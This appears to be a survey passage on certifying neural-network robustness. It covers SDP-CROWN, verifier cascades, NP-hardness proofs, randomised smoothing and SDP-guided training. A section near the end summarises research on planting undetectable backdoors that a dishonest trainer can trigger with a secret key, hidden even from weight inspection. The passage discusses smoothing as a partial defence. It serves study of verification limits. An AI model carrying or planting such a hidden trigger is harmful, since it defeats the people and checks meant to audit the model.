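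To relax it, *SDP-CROWN* writes each input as $x_i = u_i - v_i$, where $u_i$ is its positive part and $v_i$ its negative part. Neither is below zero and their product is zero. The ReLU's output is simply $u_i$, and the ball becomes a single quadratic inequality:

$$\sum_i \big(u_i^2 + v_i^2 - 2\hat x_i(u_i - v_i)\big) \;\le\; \rho^2 - \lVert\hat x\rVert_2^2 .$$

The semidefinite relaxation then needs one $3\times3$ matrix per neuron, for the products of $1$, $u_i$ and $v_i$, instead of a single matrix for all pairs of neurons. Only the ball inequality connects the neurons. If we give it a multiplier $\lambda > 0$, the problem separates into one small problem per neuron, and each has a solution in closed form. This yields

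$$h(g,\lambda) = -\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\rho^2 - \lVert\hat x\rVert_2^2\big) - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i \big(\min(0,\; b_i,\; c_i - b_i)\big)^2,\qquad b_i = g_i + \lambda\hat x_i .$$

The inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, so the verifier can adjust $\lambda$ and the slopes together by gradient steps, without calling a semidefinite solver. Each layer adds one variable to optimise, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation has on the order of $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ neurons.

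When the ball is centred at zero and $\lambda$ takes its best value, CROWN's slopes give a constant of $-\rho\lVert \min(g,0)\rVert_1$ for the box and $-\rho\lVert \min(g,0)\rVert_2$ for the ball. The $\ell_1$ norm is at most $\sqrt n$ times the $\ell_2$ norm, with equality when all $n$ entries have the same magnitude. If only one entry is nonzero, the two constants are the same. One passage of the paper describes the improvement as at least $\sqrt n$, but its theorem gives $\sqrt n$ as the maximum.

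In a small example from the paper, the network computes $-|x_1 - x_2|$ as $-\max(0, x_1-x_2) - \max(0, x_2-x_1)$, and the inputs lie in the Euclidean ball of radius 1 around $(1,1)$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is at most $\sqrt2$ in size, so the true minimum is about −1.41. Bound propagation returns −2, which is the output at $(2,0)$, a point in the box around the ball.

For SDP-CROWN, the inputs of the two hidden units lie in a ball of radius 2 around zero. CROWN's slope is $-\tfrac12$ for each unit, so the box constant is $-2(\tfrac12+\tfrac12) = -2$ and the ball constant is $-2\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14} = -\sqrt2$. The inputs of the two units sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel and SDP-CROWN's bound is $-\sqrt2$, which is exact.

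The radius of 2 in this example comes from the spectral norm (operator norm) of the weight matrix. A ReLU never increases distances, so the radius for a deeper layer is at most the original radius times the spectral norms of all the matrices before it. If each of five matrices had a norm of 4, this bound on the radius would grow by a factor of 1,024. SDP-CROWN's bound is useful only if these products stay small or another method supplies a smaller ball.

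### Results on networks with small Lipschitz bounds

The product of the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices bounds its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. SDP-CROWN retrained every network in its experiments to keep this product small. It first trained a network in the usual way, then trained a second one from scratch to reproduce the first network's outputs, with a penalty on the second network's spectral norms.

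The verifier uses the same norms, so the training of these networks is closer to certified training, and the networks are not verification-agnostic. The table gives percentages of the first 200 test images and average times per image on one GPU. The branching column shows the best of β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, each with a limit of 300 seconds, and the next column shows the result of multiplying the spectral norms alone.

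| Network | $\ell_2$ radius | Correct when unaltered | Not broken by PGD | SDP-CROWN | Best branching verifier | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 79% | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 89.5% | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (over 300 s) | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 62% | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 20% (201 s) | 39% |
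| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 66% | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 51% | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 36% (101 s) | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 74% | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (282 s) | 47.5% |

The ConvLarge network for CIFAR-10 has about 65,000 neurons and 2.5 million weights, with roughly three times as many activations as the largest network on which anyone has run the full semidefinite relaxation. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images on ConvLarge, close to the upper bound of 72.5% from PGD attacks, while the best branch-and-bound verifiers certified 6%.

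Much of that lead comes from the retraining. Multiplying the spectral norms certifies 47.5%, nearly eight times as much as branching, and takes about a second for the whole network. SDP-CROWN adds 16 percentage points on this network and on CNN-B, but only 2.5 on the large MNIST network. The fairest measure of the new bound is its gain over the product of norms, which is positive on every network in the table.

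On the small MLP, SDP-CROWN reaches 32.5%, compared with 41% for GCP-CROWN, which uses branching, and 53% for the much slower low-rank SDP. SDP-CROWN connects the neurons of a layer only through the size of their input vector and keeps no products of different neurons, so it cannot use the finer information in the full relaxation. The network is also small enough, at 200 hidden neurons, for branching to make progress.

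Retraining reduced accuracy. The retrained MLP classifies 79% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% for the adversarially trained network with the same architecture of two layers of 100 units. CNN-B's accuracy falls from 80.3% with adversarial training to 66% with retraining. Part of these differences may come from the choice of test images and other training details.

None of these experiments used adversarially trained networks, which may have much larger spectral norms. The best evidence for verification-agnostic networks under $\ell_2$ perturbations still comes from the low-rank SDP, and it covers only fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers.

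### Running verifiers in a cascade

A proof from any sound verifier is enough to certify an image, so the same verifier need not be used for all images. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) propose running several verifiers from fastest to slowest and stopping at the first proof. The cascade certifies every image that at least one of its verifiers can certify. If the LP runs first and certifies a share $p$ of the images, and the SDP takes time $T$ on average, the SDP adds only about $(1-p)T$ to the average time per image.

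The experiments run the LP first and then the SDP on the gradient-trained and LP-trained networks of 2018. On the gradient-trained network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the LP alone certified 42% of the images and the SDP alone 88%. The cascade also certified 88% and cut the average time per image from 329 to 191 minutes, a saving of 42%. On the LP-trained network, where the LP certified 82%, the time fell to 59 minutes. Both times match the formula to the nearest minute if the LP's own time is left out. They are accurate only if the images the LP cannot certify take no longer than average, and those images may well be harder.

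Maleki and colleagues also run looser versions of the SDP before the full one. Leaving out some constraints cut the time on the gradient-trained network from 329 to 152 minutes and still certified 88%. On one image, the bounds changed by less than 0.03%. But the looser versions add time when most images fail them. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, running three versions took 206 minutes per image, compared with 156 for the full version alone.

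At larger radii, the cascade appears to certify more than the LP or the SDP alone. On the gradient-trained network at $\epsilon = 0.25$, the LP certified 14%, the SDP 22% and the cascade 36%. The cascade's figure is exactly the sum of the other two, so the SDP must have failed on every image that the LP certified. A real difference between the two relaxations is unlikely to produce such a complete split. The paper mentions that the SDP solver often fails to converge on some inputs, which is a more likely cause.

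The figures for the LP-trained network are less reliable. At every radius, the paper reports the same certified share and the same average SDP time, to a hundredth of a minute, for both networks. Separate runs on different weights would not produce identical times, so one network's results were probably copied to the other. All the percentages are even, which suggests a sample of about 50 images.

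The experiments also leave out branching verifiers, although a cascade would be most useful with one as its middle stage. The $\ell_2$ results for the adversarially trained MNIST network allow a rough estimate of the time this would save. After PGD removes the images it can successfully attack and α,β-CROWN certifies 672, only 102 of the 1,000 images would go on to the low-rank SDP. If these took the average time, the cascade would take about 29 seconds per image instead of 47 and would certify at least the same 762 images.

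## Whether a certifier for arbitrary models can exist

The semidefinite relaxation leaves some robust images uncertified, branching verifiers can run out of time, and SDP-CROWN's best results came from retrained networks. A certifier for arbitrary models would have none of these weaknesses. It would be sound (never certify a non-robust input), complete (certify every robust one) and efficient, and it would accept any given network unchanged. "Efficient" means here that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, so the semidefinite relaxation is efficient even when it takes hours per image.

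| Method | Sound | Complete | Efficient | Any network, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, approving whatever it fails to break | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LP or SDP relaxation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Branch-and-bound, run to the end | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Interval bounds after certified training | yes | no | yes | no |
| Randomised smoothing | with high probability | no | yes | no, it certifies a smoothed version |

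Maleki and colleagues call their cascade of LP and SDP verifiers "model-agnostic" because its guarantees hold regardless of how the network was trained. Any sound relaxation has this property. But the share of images a relaxation certifies still depends heavily on training, so the cascade remains incomplete.

### Finding a violation is NP-complete

Verifying a model means deciding whether a given set of inputs contains one that produces a given kind of output. For robustness, the set is the perturbation ball, and the output is one where a rival class scores at least as high as the true class, so any such input is an attack.

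The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The hardest of them are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would yield one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues claimed that the question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

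The first half requires showing that every "yes" has a short proof. Katz's team used the harmful input itself, but its coordinates are real numbers, and the team did not show that a harmful input with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any harmful input produces that pattern. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, whatever the number of pixels. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions.

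The second half must show that the question is at least as hard as a known NP-complete one. The usual choice is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with up to three variables or negated variables. Katz's team used a small component to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it let every value in between through as well. They later repaired this flaw themselves. Sälzer and Lange's own repair leads to a network with a single hidden layer. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, its output is

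$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - s_j(x)\big), \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1,$$

where $s_j$ adds up $x_i$ for each plain variable in clause $j$ and $1 - x_i$ for each negated one. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs.

The first sum reaches its maximum of $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts 1 for every clause that such an assignment does not satisfy. The output can therefore reach $n/2$ if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

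For the clauses "$X_1$ or $X_2$", "not $X_1$, or $X_2$, or not $X_3$" and "not $X_2$, or $X_3$, or $X_4$", the network has 11 hidden units and a target of 2. With all variables false, the first clause fails and the output is 1. With only $X_2$ and $X_3$ true, the output is 2.

This is also a robustness question. The inputs form an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ½ around a uniformly grey image. If the true class always scores $n/2$ and the rival class scores $y(x)$, the margin is positive on the whole ball exactly when the formula has no solution. A certifier that met all four demands would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

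The general question stays hard even when the network is restricted in obvious ways. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard even if all weights and offsets come from three values (zero, one positive and one negative). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks four neurons wide and arbitrarily deep.

### Approximate answers are hard too

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that guaranteeing even an approximate answer can be hard. Let $r_0$ be the distance to the nearest adversarial example and $r$ the radius that a verifier certifies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the ratio $r_0/r$ below $(1-o(1))\ln n$ on every network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2. The theorem covers distances in the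 $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, and the proof does not automatically carry over to the norms used elsewhere in this field.

Later results are broader. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, guaranteeing any additive error smaller than ½ is hard. An error of ½ is trivial to achieve, since the verifier can always answer ½.

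Some control networks have only a few inputs, which might make them easier to verify than image classifiers. A network with $d$ inputs and $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons splits the input space into at most about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions, on each of which it is linear. A verifier can check these regions one by one. Froese and colleagues proved that this method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3SAT takes exponential time).

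### Some robust networks have no short proof

These results limit how fast a certifier can run. A related limit on the length of its proofs applies even if the certifier has unlimited time to find them.

The on-off pattern at which a network fails is a short proof that the network is not robust, but proving a network robust requires showing that no pattern fails. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if every robust network had a polynomial-length proof of robustness, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ.

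This limit applies to the semidefinite relaxation. The multipliers from its dual problem are a short proof of robustness. They contain at most five numbers per activation, and checking them takes one eigenvalue computation. If every robust network had such multipliers, NP would equal coNP. Adding more constraints of the same kind does not remove the limit as long as the proofs stay short and easy to check.

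Branching verifiers avoid the limit by producing long proofs. Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits, can output its search as a tree. Each leaf lists weights that make the constraints of that case add up to a contradiction. In the two-unit network from earlier sections, suppose that $z_1$ is off and $z_1 + z_2$ reaches 2.5. The triangle gives $z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + 1$, and adding half of $x_1 \le 1$ and half of $-x_2 \le 1$ gives $z_2 \le 2$, which contradicts the assumption that the sum reaches 2.5. The checker only has to add up inequalities, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof's size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

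### Why worst-case hardness does not settle the matter

The hardness proofs use networks that encode logical formulas. They show that every efficient certifier fails on some networks, but those networks need not resemble trained ones.

Marabou's proofs show how large the difference can be. Tests of its proof-producing version used 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The formula above allows about $50^{30}$, or $10^{51}$, linear regions per network. Marabou proved 113 properties with 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per property. The gap is enormous, although the count includes only the properties that Marabou managed to prove, and each covers only part of the input space.

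Approximation also works better in practice than in the worst case. On small networks, the fast linear bounds of Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two to three of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The number of unstable neurons probably explains much of this. Only these neurons need a case split, so a large network with few of them is effectively a small one. Adversarial training seems to help, but no theorem guarantees that training produces networks that are easy to certify. The SDP also did poorly on an ordinarily trained network and on the larger convolutional one. Ruling out a general certifier for trained networks would require hard cases that a training procedure can produce.

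### A cryptographic obstacle

Cryptography relies on problems that are hard for typical random instances, not only for contrived ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such problems to study a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. The model behaves normally, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. In the strongest version, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and the training data.

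Suppose that an honest training method produces perfectly robust networks, and that a tampered version of this kind exists for it. Every input to the tampered network has an adversarial example nearby, so a sound certifier cannot certify that network. If it did certify the honest network, its output would distinguish the two, which no efficient algorithm can do. An efficient sound certifier therefore certifies the honest network with at most negligible probability.

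The result depends on unproven but mostly standard assumptions. For networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the researchers assume it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data, a problem called sparse PCA.

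A third construction works for any model and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. However, it guarantees indistinguishability only against observers who can query the model but cannot look inside it. Verifiers read the weights, so this construction does not limit them in the same way.

The two constructions that an observer with the weights cannot detect apply to networks whose first layer is random and never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent on all layers, which is how people normally train networks. Their argument also requires honest networks to be robust, and for networks with random first layers they cite only some theory and experiments suggesting this. The obstacle is therefore a serious possibility for adversarially trained image classifiers, but it has not been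 proved.

Conversely, if interval bounds certify nearly all networks from some training method, no undetectable tampering with that method can make the networks fragile within the certified radius, because the bounds would fail to certify them, making the tampering detectable. The argument also doesn't rule out a certificate that the trainer supplies along with the network, since a dishonest trainer would have no valid one to offer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that the training ran correctly. The client would then also have to control or check the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to make the network fragile.

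### Certifiable networks exist for every continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function $f$ on a bounded, closed domain and any tolerance $\delta$, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives the range of $f$ on every box of inputs to within $\delta$. So even if a given network is hard to certify, there is always another that computes nearly the same function and can be certified with interval arithmetic, the loosest of the common bounds.

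A function of one variable shows how much the form matters. Let $f$ be 1 up to $x = 0$, fall in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$, and stay there. Two networks compute it exactly:

$$\max(0,\,1-x) - \max(0,\,-x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(0,\; 1 - \max(0,\,x)\big).$$

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2 for the first network and exactly 0 to 1 for the second. The two networks are equally robust because they compute the same function.

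The general construction cuts $f$ into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. On each slice, interval arithmetic is off by at most the slice's height, and only four slices can contribute to the error. The drawback is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an MNIST image, a grid with just two points per pixel has $2^{784}$ points, or about $10^{236}$.

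Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to most common activation functions and proved that, under standard assumptions, no construction of an interval-friendly copy can be efficient, even when starting from a robust network. Such a copy could be used to compute the original network's range, which is a hard problem. Knowing that some network for a function can be certified is therefore much weaker than knowing that a particular network can be, and there is no efficient general way to get from one to the other.

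Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which fixes the function and tolerance before choosing the network, because here the network is fixed before the specification. They also proved that for every radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify in a way that interval analysis proves robust at that radius.

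Tighter relaxations make more networks certifiable, but they do not remove the problem. In 2024, Baader and colleagues showed that, for some simple functions of several variables, even the best single-neuron relaxation cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes them. One example is the larger of two numbers, $x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, which is at most 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, reached at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The 2018 semidefinite relaxation gives $(1+\sqrt2)/2$, about 1.21, which is tighter but still not exact.

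Yuhao Mao and colleagues have since found that relaxations that treat several neurons together remain incomplete in general, even when they capture a fixed number of neurons and layers as tightly as possible. Changing the network's structure can restore completeness, but this drops the requirement to leave the network unchanged. Splitting the input region, which is a form of branching, can also restore it.

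### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes closest to a general certifier, because it works with any classifier that can be run. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class at most $p_B$, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the $\ell_2$ radius

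$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $p_B = 1 - p_A$, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The formula comes from the worst classifier consistent with $p_A$, which has a flat boundary. Moving the image a distance $r$ straight towards that boundary lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the top class's probability by $r/\sigma$. At $r = R$, the probability falls to one half, where the answer can change.

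Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and a model classifies 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies of a digit as "7". The true probability of "7" is then at least 0.90, with a 0.1% chance of error. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.32. If all 100,000 copies agreed, the lower limit would be 0.99993 and the radius 0.95. Much larger radii require more noise or vastly more samples.

The certificate's 0.1% failure probability comes from the sampling alone, so it is no higher even for a maliciously designed model. A PGD test has no comparable guarantee.

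The hardness results do not apply to smoothing because averaging makes the certified function smooth. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier instead of the original, and each prediction then takes many runs of the network. Smoothing is also incomplete, since its certificate assumes the least robust classifier with the same $p_A$, and the actual classifier may be far more robust.

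Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a similar procedure as a partial defence against their backdoors. The smoothed model is stable whatever the original model is, but it stays accurate only if the true labels and the input distribution are smooth enough. The client also needs to know how large a change to the input the backdoor requires. If that change is much larger than the noise, smoothing does not remove the backdoor, and raising the noise to match can make the model useless on clean inputs.

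An ordinary pretrained classifier usually does badly on noisy images, so $p_A$ is low and the radius is small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they certified 49% accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5. Later work put a denoising network in front of an unmodified classifier. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf image generator to denoise images for an off-the-shelf classifier, and certified 71% accuracy at the same radius without further training of either model. This is the closest anyone has come to certifying an existing model of realistic size, though the certified system includes the denoiser and the noise.

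The guarantee weakens badly for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions are $\epsilon\sqrt d$ from its centre, so an $\ell_2$ ball needs that radius to cover it. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so $\sqrt d$ is 388, and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers an $\epsilon$ of only 0.0013, a third of one brightness level. On MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.8. Certifying that radius would take a $\sigma$ of at least 0.73 even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, and that much noise obscures an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem if the noise is still drawn independently for each pixel. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that smoothing can certify with such noise shrinks roughly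 in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Smoothing has no built-in size limit because it only runs the model. Verifiers that analyse the weights do have a limit, but it depends on how much the input can change as well as on the network's size. The annual verification competition has included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with about 138 million weights, since 2022, but with tightly restricted sets of inputs. When the input can barely change, almost every neuron is stable, so the verifier has little to branch on. Proofs at radii that matter for attacks exist only for much smaller networks. SDP-CROWN handled a retrained network with about 65,000 neurons, and the full semidefinite relaxation handled about 20,000 activations without retraining.

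Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply activations together and pass them through exponentials, so fixing an on-off pattern does not make the network linear. The exact encodings for ReLU networks therefore do not apply, and verification requires new relaxations. The vision transformers that the competition added in 2023 have fewer than 100,000 weights, while large language models have billions. A useful guarantee for a language model would also require a precise description of the permitted changes to a text, which a norm ball does not provide.

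### Soundness in floating-point arithmetic

A verifier that is sound in theory can still make mistakes because it computes with rounded numbers. Marabou's proofs provide a rare measurement of how often this happens. An independent checker rejected 77 of their 1.46 million leaves, affecting 16 of the 113 properties. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed that all 77 cases were contradictory, in under 20 seconds each, so the conclusions were right even though parts of the proofs were wrong.

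This result is reassuring about accidental errors, at least on small networks. The proofs start only after Marabou has simplified the problem, so they would not reveal a mistake in that step. They also assume exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds, and Szász and colleagues exploited that difference. For a network from an untrusted source, a sound certifier would have to model the rounding of the actual hardware and software, including the order in which they add numbers.

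Semidefinite certificates have the same weakness, because the final bound is very sensitive to errors in the smallest eigenvalue. A rigorous proof would need a guaranteed limit on the rounding error in that eigenvalue.

### Training with global semidefinite bounds

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the certifier doesn't have to work for arbitrary models. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) trained networks to satisfy a property on an entire region rather than just a small ball around a test image. The networks classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The property is that the output is never positive in the ball of radius 1, which guarantees the right answer for every point on the inner sphere.

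Ordinary training produced networks with perfect test scores that still had adversarial examples. When a network did become safe, its weights were so large that neither the semidefinite relaxation nor linear bounds could prove it was safe. Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore included the semidefinite bound in training. Their algorithm alternates between improving the multipliers that prove the bound and adjusting the weights, so that accuracy rises while the proven maximum stays at or below zero. A standard solver then recomputes the bound. All the networks in the table have two hidden layers and satisfy the property.

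| Inputs | Accuracy | Training time | Verification with SDP | Verification with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 9 | 93.0% | 22 s | 2.4 s | 508 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

The branching verifier's running time grows very large because the region is large and the verifier has to split nearly every neuron. The comparison favours the SDP because training shaped these networks to suit it. Still, branching fails here on networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, while the SDP proof takes seconds.

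The guarantee covers only the inner sphere, where every point is classified correctly, so all the errors fall on the outer sphere. With equal numbers of points on both, 91.8% accuracy means the largest network misclassifies about 16% of the outer points. The method cannot extend the guarantee to the outer sphere, because a convex relaxation of a sphere includes everything inside it. Requiring a non-negative output across that relaxation would force the network to output zero on the whole inner ball.

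The method also works poorly for boxes. When Soletskyi and Dalrymple replaced the spheres with the surfaces of two $\ell_\infty$ boxes, accuracy fell from 98.6% with two inputs to 61.7% with five (guessing would give 50%). They suspect that the bound is too loose to guide training. This fits their theory for wide random networks, in which the semidefinite bound stays constant on a Euclidean ball as the number of inputs $d$ grows, but can grow like $\sqrt d$ on a box. The linear bounds grow like $d$ on both.
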